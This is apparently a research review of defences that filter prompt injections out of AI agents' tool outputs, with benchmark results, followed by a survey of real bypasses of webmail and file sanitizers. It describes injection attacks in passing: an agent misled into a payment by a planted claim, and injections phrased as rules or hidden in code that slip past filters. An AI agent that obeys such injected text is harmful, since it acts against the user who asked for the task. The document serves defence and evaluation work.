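The filter improves security for all three models, but the case for using it is much stronger with GPT-4o than with Gemini or Claude. With the basic version, Gemini completed 66 of the 97 tasks, down from 77 without the filter. Some of that drop may be noise, and Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility. Claude already resisted about 95% of the attacks without the filter. The basic version lowered its attack success rate by 3.8 percentage points and its utility without an attack by 4.1.

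CommandSans compares its model with a similar one trained to mark malicious injections instead of instructions in general. That model only cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 34.67% to 21.92%, and it made no difference on Claude. This supports the paper's central idea that it is easier to learn to recognize instructions to an AI than to recognize malicious ones.

Training on attacks did not help on every test, though. On InjecAgent, whose attacks open with conspicuous commands, the basic version cut the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 46.4% to 29.1%, and the augmented version cut it to 4.6%. On BIPIA, which places less obvious instructions inside emails, tables, articles and code, the basic version reduced GPT-4o's overall rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, but the augmented version reduced it only to 26.5%. The extra examples may have biased the classifier toward conspicuous attacks.

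On BIPIA's questions about code, the attack success rate fell only from 35.5% without a filter to 35.0% with the basic version and 33.0% with the augmented one. When Das and colleagues examined the results by hand, they found that the filter had correctly removed the malicious instruction but left the malicious code that came with it. The code was harmless data by the filter's definition because it wasn't addressed to an AI, so the model could still pass it on to the user. Human attackers invited by the team found a related gap by phrasing a demand as a rule instead of a command.

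### Quoting the injection, or finding the sentence that doesn't fit

PromptArmor, a defence from 2025, uses an ordinary language model to find injections. The model reads the tool output, decides whether it contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected words. A separate program looks for those words in the original, allowing for small copying errors, and deletes them. The model never writes the version that the agent reads, so it can't paraphrase a price or a date.

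This approach needs no training, and a developer can switch to a better model when one appears. But the model has to judge whether text is malicious, which CommandSans tries to avoid. The model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can target it directly.

Datta, Umble and colleagues (May 2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compared their own filter, SONAR, with PromptArmor running on a model of 8 billion parameters. On two kinds of injected task that involved comparing a pair of sentences, they report attack success rates of 100% and 99.5% for PromptArmor and another simple defence, and 8.7% and 1.7% for SONAR. A request to compare two sentences is not obviously malicious, which may be why the small model did not flag it. A stronger model might do considerably better.

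SONAR looks for sentences that don't fit the user's request. It uses a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs a probability for each answer and cannot write text or act on what it reads.

The filter first splits the tool output into sentences and gives each one two scores. The alignment score, *a*, is the probability that the user's request implies the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it. An ordinary fact scores close to zero, because a request to summarise a document neither implies nor contradicts the company's revenue. The second score, *c*, is the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. SONAR then combines them into a measure of suspicion:

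suspicion = z(*c*) + z(−*a*)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that text. A sentence becomes a "seed" for deletion if its suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. SONAR can catch mild contradictions because it compares sentences within one text. In a technical manual where most sentences have a contradiction score of about 0.02, a sentence with a score of 0.20 stands out, even though 0.20 is low in absolute terms.

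SONAR also makes any sentence a seed if the model rates it more likely than not to be a command. This second test does not check whom the command addresses, so SONAR could easily delete the supplier's request that Marta confirm quantities by Thursday, which CommandSans is designed to keep.

Next, SONAR removes neighbouring sentences that also fit the request poorly or that are closely tied to a seed. This step matters because injections often run over several sentences. When Datta and colleagues deleted only the seeds, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% when they used the complete filter. Finally, the filter joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

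The tests covered five open models: Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from late 2023, and Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 7B from 2024. These models answered questions about text and did not act as agents with tools. In the detailed tests on Llama 3 8B, SONAR kept the success rate of every attack type below 2%. On BIPIA's code tasks, its attack success rate was the lowest of the defences compared, but still 15%.

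Datta and colleagues varied the threshold for seeds and found that the results did not change, which they take to mean that injected sentences stand out very clearly. But the texts in that test may simply have been too short for the threshold to matter, averaging 2.2 sentences without an attack and 3.2 with the simplest one. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no value can lie 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so SONAR must rely on its test for commands or on its fallback rule, which selects the most suspicious sentence when none qualifies.

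The fallback rule also applies to harmless text, so SONAR normally deletes at least one sentence from every text that has more than one. On clean inputs, this lowered the share of tasks the models carried out by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The measure doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so a model that attempted the task without a fact it needed could still score well.

SONAR is fast enough for routine use. On clean text, it took about 42 milliseconds on a single graphics card. PromptArmor took 136 milliseconds, and DataFilter, the filter by Wang and colleagues that writes out a cleaned copy of the text, took about 600.

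## How do language models rewrite or extract tool outputs?

DataFilter took more than ten times as long as SONAR in that test because it writes out a new version of the text, one token at a time. Writing gives a filter more freedom, since it can copy everything except the injection, pull out a few values, or reword the whole text. But it can also change a price or a date by mistake.

### DataFilter

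Wang and colleagues built DataFilter in October 2025 from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model released in July 2024. It takes as input the user's task and the untrusted data, separated by a special token. It should output the data with the injection removed and everything else copied exactly.

The training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | ⟨u, x⟩)

Here *u* is the user's task, *x* is the untrusted data, and ⟨u, x⟩ is the two combined into one input. The correct cleaned text is x_clean, and θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The formula computes a penalty from the probability that the model would write exactly x_clean. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the formula penalizes the model for dropping a harmless price as well as for keeping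 part of an injection.

This kind of training needs many examples of *x*, each paired with the right answer. Wang and colleagues made them from the 19,000 examples in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, that include data, such as a passage to summarise. They inserted the instruction and data from a second example into the first, and the right answer was the first example's data alone. Each example appears once unchanged, to teach the filter to leave harmless text alone, and once with each of three styles of attack. The inserted instructions are ordinary requests, so the filter learns to spot any instruction that doesn't belong to the task, whether or not it is malicious.

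Early versions of the filter had two faults. One was that after deleting an injection, the filter sometimes invented a continuation instead of copying the rest of the data. Llama was originally trained to continue any text plausibly, and the deletion seems to have triggered that behavior. For an agent, this could be worse than over-removal, because an invented delivery date looks just like a real one. To correct it, Wang and colleagues cut off the last third or half of the harmless data in 20% of the attacked training examples and removed all of it in another 15%. The correct outputs for those examples ended abruptly or were empty, which taught the filter to stop where the data stopped.

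The other fault was that the filter copied the text endlessly instead of producing the token that ends its output. Llama's input already uses that token to separate messages, which apparently caused this, since the filter's job is to repeat its input. Wang and colleagues added a new token that marks only the end of the cleaned data.

Tools often return data as JSON, a format made of named fields, and one missing bracket can make it unreadable to software. DataFilter sometimes produced invalid JSON when it rewrote a whole JSON text. A conventional program therefore splits the JSON into fields, sends each field's name and value through the filter separately, and puts the results back into the original structure. This resembles content disarm and reconstruction (CDR), except that a language model decides what to keep in each field.

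The user's task was essential. A version trained without it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by discarding everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless instructions the agent needed.

Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each of three test sets. SEP consists of general instruction-following tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo involve tools.

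| Defence | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDojo utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 38.6% | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 4.0% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 79.4% |

The three attack success rates average 2.2% for DataFilter and 5.9% for PromptArmor. Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor because its developers had not released their code, so the original might do better. These were fixed attacks, and attacks aimed at the filter succeed far more often.

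They also report an average utility loss of 1.0%, which combines a loss of two percentage points on AgentDojo with a tiny gain on AlpacaEval 2. The AgentDojo figure is the better guide for agents, because only 208 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 tasks include any data to filter. The AgentDojo loss amounts to two fewer completed tasks out of 97, which could be noise, though other researchers have since measured larger losses.

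DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long. In InjecAgent, that message contains tool descriptions, examples and policies as well as the user's question, and the filter did well only when it received the question alone. Developers therefore have to extract the question before using the filter.

### Prompting a general model to clean the text

A developer can also prompt a capable model to clean tool outputs without training it for the job. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter, the Sanitizer, in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Its prompt contains the user's task and the tool output, and tells the model to remove any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task, keep the original format, and explain what it removed. They used the same prompt for every model and test set.

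On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 57.69% to zero. Utility without an attack fell from 83.02% to 74.09%, while utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 69.15%.

The loss without an attack may be larger than that, because an appendix to the same paper gives 67.68% for the Sanitizer instead of 74.09%. The undefended figure is the same in both places, so the loss is either 9 or 15 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer. They attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the Sanitizer deleting something the agent needed. They also report that the Sanitizer never mistook harmless content for an attack, which is hard to reconcile with those two deletions.

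The filter makes the agent worse at its job in ordinary conditions but better at it under attack. This is because an injection also distracts the agent from the user's task, as in the tests of SPILLWAY. With the injection removed, the agent performs almost as well as it does with the filter and no attacker, so during an attack the filter restores more performance than it takes away.

But some of the rise comes from how AgentDojo scores tasks. One task asks the agent to summarise an article and send it to a colleague, and the scoring program checks that the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message. An agent that sends the summary plus a second message has done what the user asked, but it fails the check. In other tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no defence could enable the agent to complete the task.

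Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these faults and ran the test again with a similar attack. The Sanitizer made the agent much safer but barely raised its utility under attack, which was 72.19% with no defence and 72.59% with the Sanitizer. The attacker reached their goal in 34% of the undefended cases, so the agent must often have done both the user's job and the attacker's.

The effect on utility varied between models. Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B lost about ten percentage points with the Sanitizer and Qwen3 32B lost about one. On τ-bench, a customer service test, GPT-4o's utility rose from 52% to 59%, and the attack success rate fell from 56% to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take these zero success rates largely as evidence that the standard attacks are too weak, and they found stronger attacks that got past the Sanitizer.

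They also tested a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. With the Minimizer alone, the attack success rate was 18.15%. Adding it to the Sanitizer did not improve security on AgentDojo and reduced utility when there was no attack to 58.41%.

### Rewriting only before a risky action

DataFilter and the Sanitizer process every tool output, though nearly all outputs are harmless. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) instead runs only when the agent proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message or paying a bill. It measures whether the user's request or something the agent has read is driving that action.

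The measurement removes one part of the agent's input at a time:

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C \ X)

*Y* is the proposed action, *C* is the agent's full context, and *C* \ *X* is that context without *X*, which is either the user's request or a single tool output. The difference, Δ, is large if removing *X* makes the action much less likely. CausalArmor divides Δ by the action's length in tokens so that long and short actions are comparable.

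Suppose Marta's assistant proposes a bank transfer. If removing her request makes the transfer half as likely, the request scores 0.7 before the adjustment for length. If removing the supplier's email makes it a hundred times less likely, the email scores 4.6. The email has more influence than Marta's request, so CausalArmor rewrites the email. By default, it rewrites any tool output that scores higher than the user's request. Operators can raise a threshold to make it rewrite more outputs, up to all of them.

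Commercial models usually do not provide the probabilities needed, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them all in one batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrites the suspicious output, given the user's request and the tool the agent was going to use.

CausalArmor also erases any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the suspicious output, and has the agent choose its action again. Kim and colleagues show why with a task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice. The attacker had added a false claim that the agent must make a payment before it could see the full notice. A filter removed the claim, but the agent had already repeated it in its notes and went on to make the payment. Across all their tests, erasing the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

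The following results are from AgentDojo with its standard attack. Time is measured with no attack under way and is relative to the undefended agent. PromptArmor checks every tool output.

| Model | Defence | Utility without attack | Time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.61% | 1.00 | 32.47% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.24% | 2.44 | 0.63% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.26% | 1.30 | 0.62% |
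| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.44% | 1.00 | 2.32% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.23% | 2.20 | 0.00% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.47% | 1.27 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.78% | 1.00 | 5.06% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.32% | 1.78 | 0.11% |
| | CausalArmor | 86.60% | 1.22 | 0.11% |

CausalArmor was as secure as PromptArmor, much faster, and less disruptive to ordinary work. Kim and colleagues describe its utility as close to that of an undefended agent, which is generous for the two stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro completed about six fewer tasks out of 97 with CausalArmor, and attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without it.

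CausalArmor helps more when attacks are stronger. In a simulated shop, an attacking model read the conversation with the customer and used it to tailor changes to the product catalogue. The attack succeeded in 89% of cases against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro, and in fewer than 4% against CausalArmor. When there was no attack, CausalArmor reduced utility by less than three percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

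Pr(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β + γ)

*T* is the number of steps the agent takes, and *M* is the number of harmful actions open to it. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ is the extra margin that the rewriting adds. The risk shrinks exponentially as β + γ grows. However, the proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the rewriting works. It shows how much good rewriting would reduce the risk, but not whether Gemini 2.5 Flash is good at rewriting.

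The design has two further weaknesses. Like SPILLWAY's check, it does nothing about an injection that only changes the agent's answer, because no risky action takes place. It may also raise false alarms when the user has delegated a decision. If Marta tells her assistant to do whatever the supplier's email asks, the email will determine what the assistant does next, and the result will depend on how well the second model rewrites the email.

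### Extracting only the values the agent needs

An agent emailing a supplier may call a tool that returns the supplier's whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker could hide an injection. The agent needs only the email address, so the defense in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) passes on the address and discards the rest.

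When the agent decides to call a tool, a model first specifies what data the tool should return, what format the data should have, and what limits the values should obey. An age, for example, should be a number from 0 to 120. After the tool responds, the model extracts only the data that meets those conditions. This is close to the allow list that file sanitizers use, except that a language model both writes and applies the rules.

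Extraction doesn't help when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second module, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module prompts the model to remove the words responsible. The table shows the AgentDojo results for extraction followed by this check.

| Model | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
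|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| | Extraction and check | 48.45% | 52.37% | 0.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.48% | 35.09% | 22.23% |
| | Extraction and check | 28.87% | 26.03% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.51% | 65.96% | 29.82% |
| | Extraction and check | 45.36% | 47.42% | 0.11% |

The attack success rates are excellent, but Qwen3 32B lost almost half of its completed tasks, and all three models did worse under attack than with no defence. The check caused about half of Qwen's loss because it often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed it. With extraction alone, Qwen's utility was 63.92%, rising to 72.16% when the extracting model could also read the conversation so far. This extra context made the other two models do worse.

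Two of the defended models did slightly better under attack than with no attack. Yu and colleagues say the extra processing causes mistakes in normal use but helps more than it hurts during an attack. That explains a smaller loss under attack, but not why the same defended agent would do better with an attacker than without one. A simpler explanation is that the two scores cover different mixes of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks but 949 attacked cases, so some tasks must count more often than others in the score under attack.

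A strict format also doesn't ensure that a value is true. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor and an injected sentence that supplies a wrong email address for the doctor. The address is in the right format, so the filter passes it on. Their defence does not cover this kind of attack, and AgentDojo mostly does not test for it.

### Paraphrasing

In paraphrasing, a model rewords the whole tool output in the hope of turning commands into neutral description. One objection is that an accurate paraphrase of a request still conveys the request. If an injection reads like company policy, a careful paraphraser might well preserve it.

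*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested paraphrasing on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agent's own model reworded whatever the agent was about to read, and was told to remove instructions but leave code, file paths and numbers unchanged. On a set of tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them, paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points, from 58.2% to about 42%. But it made attacks slightly more successful against two of the five models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

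The instruction to preserve code may be part of the problem, since an injection hidden in a code comment would survive. Nguyen and colleagues got better results from a defence that takes much less compute. They told the agent to follow only the user's original instruction and repeated the reminder after everything it read, and the average fell to 14.3%. For four of the models, they ran the paraphraser on only seven of the ten tasks, so these comparisons are approximate.

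Results on real documents are even worse. For *PARSE* (June 2026), Pai collected 122 extracts of up to 500 words from company filings, US regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. A model then wrote an injection for each in the document's professional style. The attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 31 documents with no defence and on 30 with paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also reduced utility from 91.8% to 82.8%. In an earlier study of artificial documents, Pai found that paraphrasing cut the success of similar attacks by 55% to 84%.

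One of Pai's examples illustrates the loss of utility. A company reported that sales in one division had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, and stated how much of the increase came from acquisitions. The paraphrase summarized this as substantial growth from expansion and acquisitions and left out every figure, so an agent could not calculate anything from it.

Pai's own filter, also called PARSE, tries to prevent this. It first scores each document for how much it tells the reader to do. If the score is high, a model lists the document's facts and rates each sentence for the likelihood that it is an injection. A second model rewrites the suspicious sentences but has to keep every listed fact, and a final check sends the text back once if any are missing. (The same rule would protect a hostile instruction that the first model had listed as a fact.)

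PARSE reduced the number of successful attacks from 31 to 19, with a utility of 86.9%. Pai compared seven defences, which makes a lucky result more likely, and so set a stricter standard of evidence, which PARSE did not meet. Placing markers around the untrusted text left 23 successful attacks and a utility of 92.6%, with almost no overhead. Preventing four more attacks than the markers did is too small a gain to justify much added complexity.

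PARSE also treats low-scoring documents strangely. These look safe, yet it rewords them throughout with a plain paraphrase, the method that showed no benefit in the same study. 59% of the documents took that route. Documents that look risky keep their unsuspicious sentences word for word. Pai did not keep the individual results, so we can't tell how many attacks got through on each route.

### What survives and what it costs

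| Design | Original wording that reaches the agent | Extra model work |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | Nearly all, copied out by a small model | One pass for each field name and value |
| Sanitizer | Nearly all, copied out by a general model | One call for each tool output |
| CausalArmor | All, unless an output drives a risky action | One batch of scores for each risky action, plus any rewriting |
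| Tool Result Parsing | A few values, or a long text after checking | At least two calls for each tool output |
| Paraphrasing | Little besides code and numbers | One call for each text |
| PARSE | Facts and unsuspicious sentences in risky documents, little in others | Three to five calls for each document |

Designs that kept more of the original wording generally kept more utility, but the tests used different models and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the designs. The table also omits the size of the model that rewrites or extracts the text. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds a little over half a second to an AgentDojo task. That was 17.5% of the total time with GPT-4o but 4% with GPT-5.1, a slower model from November 2025. The added cost was less than 0.05 cents per task. Longer documents would cost more, since the filter has to write out every word it keeps.

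The Sanitizer does the same copying with a much larger model. The agent system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens with the Sanitizer as it did with no defense, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

CausalArmor avoids most of this work, but only while attacks are rare. When every task contained AgentDojo's standard attack, an agent using CausalArmor took 1.4 to 2 times as long as an undefended agent. PARSE costs about one cent per document, and an organisation can run it once, when a document enters its collection, rather than each time an agent reads the document. That suits an archive of contracts better than an inbox, where the agent may read most messages only once.

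## How have file and email sanitizers been bypassed?

File and email sanitizers are much older than agent filters, so attackers have had more time to find ways past them. Many of the best-documented failures are in webmail, which has to display a stranger's formatting in the reader's browser while removing any code that could run. If the webmail program misses a script, the script runs with the reader's access and can copy the mailbox or steal the password. This attack is called cross-site scripting, and often the victim only has to open the message.

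Most of these failures come from a few false assumptions. One is that the next program will read the content the same way the sanitizer did.

### Two programs read the same content differently

A gateway has to find an attachment before it can clean it. Emails follow a standard called MIME, which defines how to mark where each attachment begins and ends. Chen (2026) explains in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* that gateways and mail programs often use different software to read these marks, and recover from errors in different ways. An attacker can exploit these differences to make the gateway miss an attachment that the recipient can still open. If the gateway misses Marta's spreadsheet, the macro stays in it.

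Researchers have mostly looked for these disagreements by hand. *Inbox Invasion* (2025) describes a systematic method and tests it on 16 attachment detectors from services such as Gmail and iCloud and on seven mail programs, including Outlook. Chen advises mail systems to validate messages as they arrive and decode them strictly. That would probably also block some legitimate messages from badly written software.

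In November 2024 attackers exploited a parsing flaw in MDaemon, an email server with its own webmail. The attack was part of Operation RoundPress, a spying campaign that the security firm ESET (2025) considers most likely the work of Sednit, a Russia-aligned group. According to ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity, MDaemon's parser could misjudge where inert text ended and treat what followed as a live part of the page. The attackers sent the email to two state-owned defence companies and an air transport company in Ukraine. Their script could steal messages, contacts, passwords and the secret that generates two-factor login codes. ESET reported the flaw on the day it detected the email, and MDaemon's developers released a fix 13 days later.

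Zeino-Mahmalat (2024) reports in *Government Emails at Risk* that Roundcube, an open-source webmail program popular with universities and government agencies, searched a simplified copy of each message's style rules for forbidden terms and then gave the browser the original. The copy and the original differed enough for a forbidden rule to get through. Such a rule could not run a script by itself, but it could help an attacker extract information needed for a larger attack. The repaired program no longer relies on the simplified copy.

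Files can also get past detection when software misjudges their type. Koch and colleagues' study of polyglot files cites 2012 work by Jana and Shmatikov in which ambiguous files got past 20 of 36 malware detectors. Jana and Shmatikov argued that checking every file against every format, the obvious remedy, would take too long.

Gmail uses a machine learning model to identify each file's type and send the file to a suitable detector. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that changing a few bytes could make the open-source version of this model send malicious Word and PDF files to the wrong detector. Working with researchers at Gmail, they built samples that evaded the whole production system. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) also depends on identifying a file's type correctly.

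A file that can be read as two formats can do harm without running any code. Koch and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Dan-Sabin Popescu made a bank transfer request that was both a PDF and a picture. The picture showed a much larger amount than the PDF, and the victim's digital signature on the PDF remained valid for the picture. A sanitizer that rebuilt the request as an ordinary PDF before the victim signed it would have removed the larger amount.

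### Content that the rules leave out

Attackers can bypass a sanitizer through content that it never processes. Zimbra, a webmail suite used by governments and companies, copied one field of each calendar invitation into the page without cleaning it. The developers fixed this in March 2024, but WeLiveSecurity reports that the hacking group Sednit used the flaw that year, presumably against servers without the update. Most of the campaign's targets that year were Ukrainian government bodies or defence companies in Bulgaria and Romania.

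In March 2026, attackers again used calendar invitations, this time to exploit a flaw in the webmail program SOGo. *Operation RoundPress Rolls on with More Half-Click Webmail Zero-Days from TA458*, by the security firm Proofpoint, reports that the developer did not yet know about the flaw and that the attackers' malware steals passwords, contacts and emails. Proofpoint alerted the developer, which fixed the flaw in version 5.12.8.

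Sanitizers can also miss entire file types. Until August 2024, Roundcube cleaned attached web pages and SVG pictures before displaying them but showed every other type of attachment unchanged. Zeino-Mahmalat found that some of these other types could run scripts, so a single click could expose the victim's emails and contacts. An earlier fix had disabled the button for opening one such type but left the unsafe display in place. Since the 2024 fix, Roundcube shows risky types as plain text and tells the browser not to run scripts in attachments.

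### Changes made after cleaning

Roundcube's most serious flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2024-42009, was in how it altered messages after cleaning them. Zeino-Mahmalat found no fault in the sanitizer itself, which cleaned each message as a complete web page. Roundcube then changed the result to fit inside its own page. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2024-42009* (2024).

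One of these alterations used a simple text search to find and replace outdated colour settings. The search could match the wrong text and delete too much, which could make the browser read a harmless value as an instruction to run code. Zeino-Mahmalat calls this "desanitization". Roundcube's maintainers removed the step and made the sanitizer convert the colours instead.

Roundcube's developers released the fix on 4 August 2024, but attackers were still finding unpatched servers ten months later. CERT Polska's *UNC1151 exploiting Roundcube to steal user credentials in a spearphishing campaign* (2025) describes emails to Polish organisations that looked like requests for an invoice. Opening one on an unpatched server installed a background script, which copied the user's password at the next login. At one affected organisation, the attackers then examined the contents of mailboxes, downloaded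 the address book, and used some accounts to send more phishing emails. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, attributes the campaign to a group that Google links to the Belarusian government.

Proofpoint's *TA488 Targets Zimbra Mailservers with Half-Click Exploits* describes a later Zimbra flaw in which the sanitizer itself could create a working script, by removing certain styling directives and joining the text left on either side. A Russia-aligned group exploited this for at least five months in 2025, before Zimbra's developers released a patch. It targeted Ukrainian government bodies and American organisations in government, science and defence.

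NSA's *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign* (2026), a joint warning with agencies from 15 other countries, lists what the attackers tried to take, including the last 90 days of email, the organisation's address directory, passwords and two-factor codes. The script also tried to create an additional password that would let the attackers return without a two-factor code. The attack was still working on unpatched servers when NSA (2026) announced the warning in July, eight months after the patch.

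### Flaws in the sanitizer's own parser

A sanitizer has to read a hostile file to clean it, and in 2021 that made GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, vulnerable to attack. According to Patch Day Alert's *GitLab CVE-2021-22205*, GitLab used a program called ExifTool to strip metadata from uploaded images. ExifTool had a flaw in how it read DjVu, a format for scanned documents, and could run code that an attacker had put in the file, even if the attacker had no account on the server. Botnets and programs that mine cryptocurrency attacked GitLab servers on a large scale.

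According to the GCVE vulnerability record (2021), the flaw affects ExifTool versions from 7.44 up to, but not including, 12.24. A researcher reported it through GitLab's reward programme, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it as one that attackers have exploited (GCVE, 2021). SAINT's *GitLab ExifTool uploaded image command injection* (2021) advises upgrading GitLab to 13.8.8, 13.9.6, 13.10.3 or later.

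In this case the cleaning step created the danger, because a server that stored the images without reading their metadata would not have run the code. Running ExifTool in an isolated environment, as Koch and colleagues recommend for their own image sanitizer, would have limited the damage.

### Files the sanitizer cannot open

Koch and colleagues describe an attack that began with a password-protected ZIP file attached to a phishing email and delivered the banking trojan IcedID. One security firm ranked IcedID as the fourth most widespread type of malware in 2022. Whether a locked ZIP reaches the recipient depends on the email gateway's settings.

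An administrator may let locked files through because the company's accountants and lawyers send them every day. If one turns out to be malicious, the software has still worked as configured, so the vendor has no flaw to patch. Such failures are therefore unlikely to appear in vulnerability records, however common they are. The same applies to formats that a sanitizer does not support. Holding all these files for review would close the gap, but it would also delay harmless ones.

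### Why known flaws do not give a bypass rate

The flaws in this record are in webmail programs and a general-purpose metadata tool, not in commercial CDR products. This is only weak evidence that CDR products are safer, because Roundcube and ExifTool are open source and outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial product's code.

Even a complete list of flaws would not show how often sanitizers fail, because it would not include how many hostile files or messages arrive or how many get through. For example, at least three groups have used a single flaw, CVE-2024-42009: the group that attacked Polish organisations, the group behind Operation RoundPress, and a group that Proofpoint suspects is aligned with China. The third group has used it since May 2026 against physics and engineering departments at American and Canadian universities.

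Other attacks fail because the sanitizer already blocks them. WeLiveSecurity describes an attempt by Sednit against Horde, another webmail program, that probably could not have worked because Horde's filter had removed that kind of code since 2007. Nobody publishes a count of such failures, so successful attacks are easier to find than failed ones.

The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look. CERT Polska examined Polish email providers in 2021 and 2022 and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities. Some flaws never get a CVE number. Proofpoint found attackers exploiting a flaw in Kerio, an old webmail product, but nobody issued a number because the affected version was so outdated.

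Published descriptions may also be too vague to show which assumption failed. Proofpoint's *Cleaning Out Inboxes* covers a July 2026 campaign against Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's webmail for Exchange servers, but describes the flaw only as inadequate cleaning of the message's HTML. It is much clearer about the consequences. The attackers' script could give everyone in the organisation access to the victim's mailbox, and changing the password or reinstalling the computer did not remove that access. The targets included government bodies in the United States and Europe, and telecommunications, finance, hospitality and aerospace companies.

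### The tests that are missing

The best way to estimate a bypass rate would be to attack the products under controlled conditions. Koch and colleagues did not test commercial CDR products against polyglots, and they left the search for CDR bypasses in general to future work.

Vendors publish other evidence, but it does not fill this gap. OPSWAT, for example, released a report on real malicious documents that its product had disarmed. It can show that the product works on some attacks, but it does not give a failure rate. The commercial laboratory tests described earlier do include a score, but a perfect score on a prepared set of files does not show what happens when an attacker can try again.

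A more useful test would let independent researchers revise their files after seeing what a named product did to the previous ones. It would report how many files they tried and count blocked files separately from rebuilt ones. The researchers would also need to open the results in the programs recipients use, because a difference between how the sanitizer and Word read a document may only become visible in Word.

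Such tests may be rare partly because vendors would probably have to cooperate. But that cooperation is possible, since Gmail's researchers helped Nasr and colleagues attack a system that Gmail was using.

### Repairing flaws and removing whole classes of attack

These flaws are specific enough to fix. MDaemon's developers could correct the error in their parser, and Roundcube's maintainers could move one step into the sanitizer. Once a server has the fix, that attack stops working on it, but there is no comparable fix for a text filter that misinterprets a sentence.

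A repair can take time to arrive, though, and even longer to reach every server:

| Webmail flaw | Repaired | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbra, calendar field | March 2024 | 2024, after the repair |
| Roundcube, changes after cleaning | August 2024 | January 2025 to at least May 2026 |
| MDaemon, parser error | November 2024 | From 1 November 2024, before the repair |
| Zimbra, text joined by removal | November 2025 | July 2025 to at least July 2026 |
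| Outlook Web Access | May 2026 | July 2026, possibly also before the repair |
| SOGo, calendar invitations | 2026 | From March 2026, before the repair |

Attackers exploited three of the six flaws, and possibly a fourth, before a patch existed, and four of the six afterwards. Prompt updates prevent the later attacks, but an organisation needs a second barrier to protect it from the earlier ones.

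Zeino-Mahmalat recommends such barriers for webmail. The program can display each message in a separate frame where the browser refuses to run scripts, so a script that the sanitizer misses has no effect. It can also clean the message in the browser, and should avoid altering it afterwards. When Zeino-Mahmalat examined Roundcube, its page had neither the separate frame nor a policy restricting scripts, so one surviving script was enough to take over the mailbox.

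Stricter forms of reconstruction can remove a whole class of attack, including attacks that nobody has discovered. If a gateway converts Marta's order form to a flat image, no macro can survive. A sanitizer that writes a new message from permitted elements also avoids the problem in Zimbra, because it does not join the remaining pieces of the sender's code. Both the gateway and the sanitizer still have to read the original, so neither would prevent an attack like the one on ExifTool. A sanitizer therefore also needs to be isolated, however strictly it rebuilds content.

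Koch and colleagues recommend CDR for every format that a tool can reliably rebuild, and a trained detector for more complex formats. They also suggest that designers of new formats require an identifying mark at the start of the file, so that one file could not be valid in two formats with different marks. Existing formats are harder to change. ZIP and DICOM, which hospitals use for medical scans, are flexible by design, and a strict rule would make an enormous number of old files invalid.

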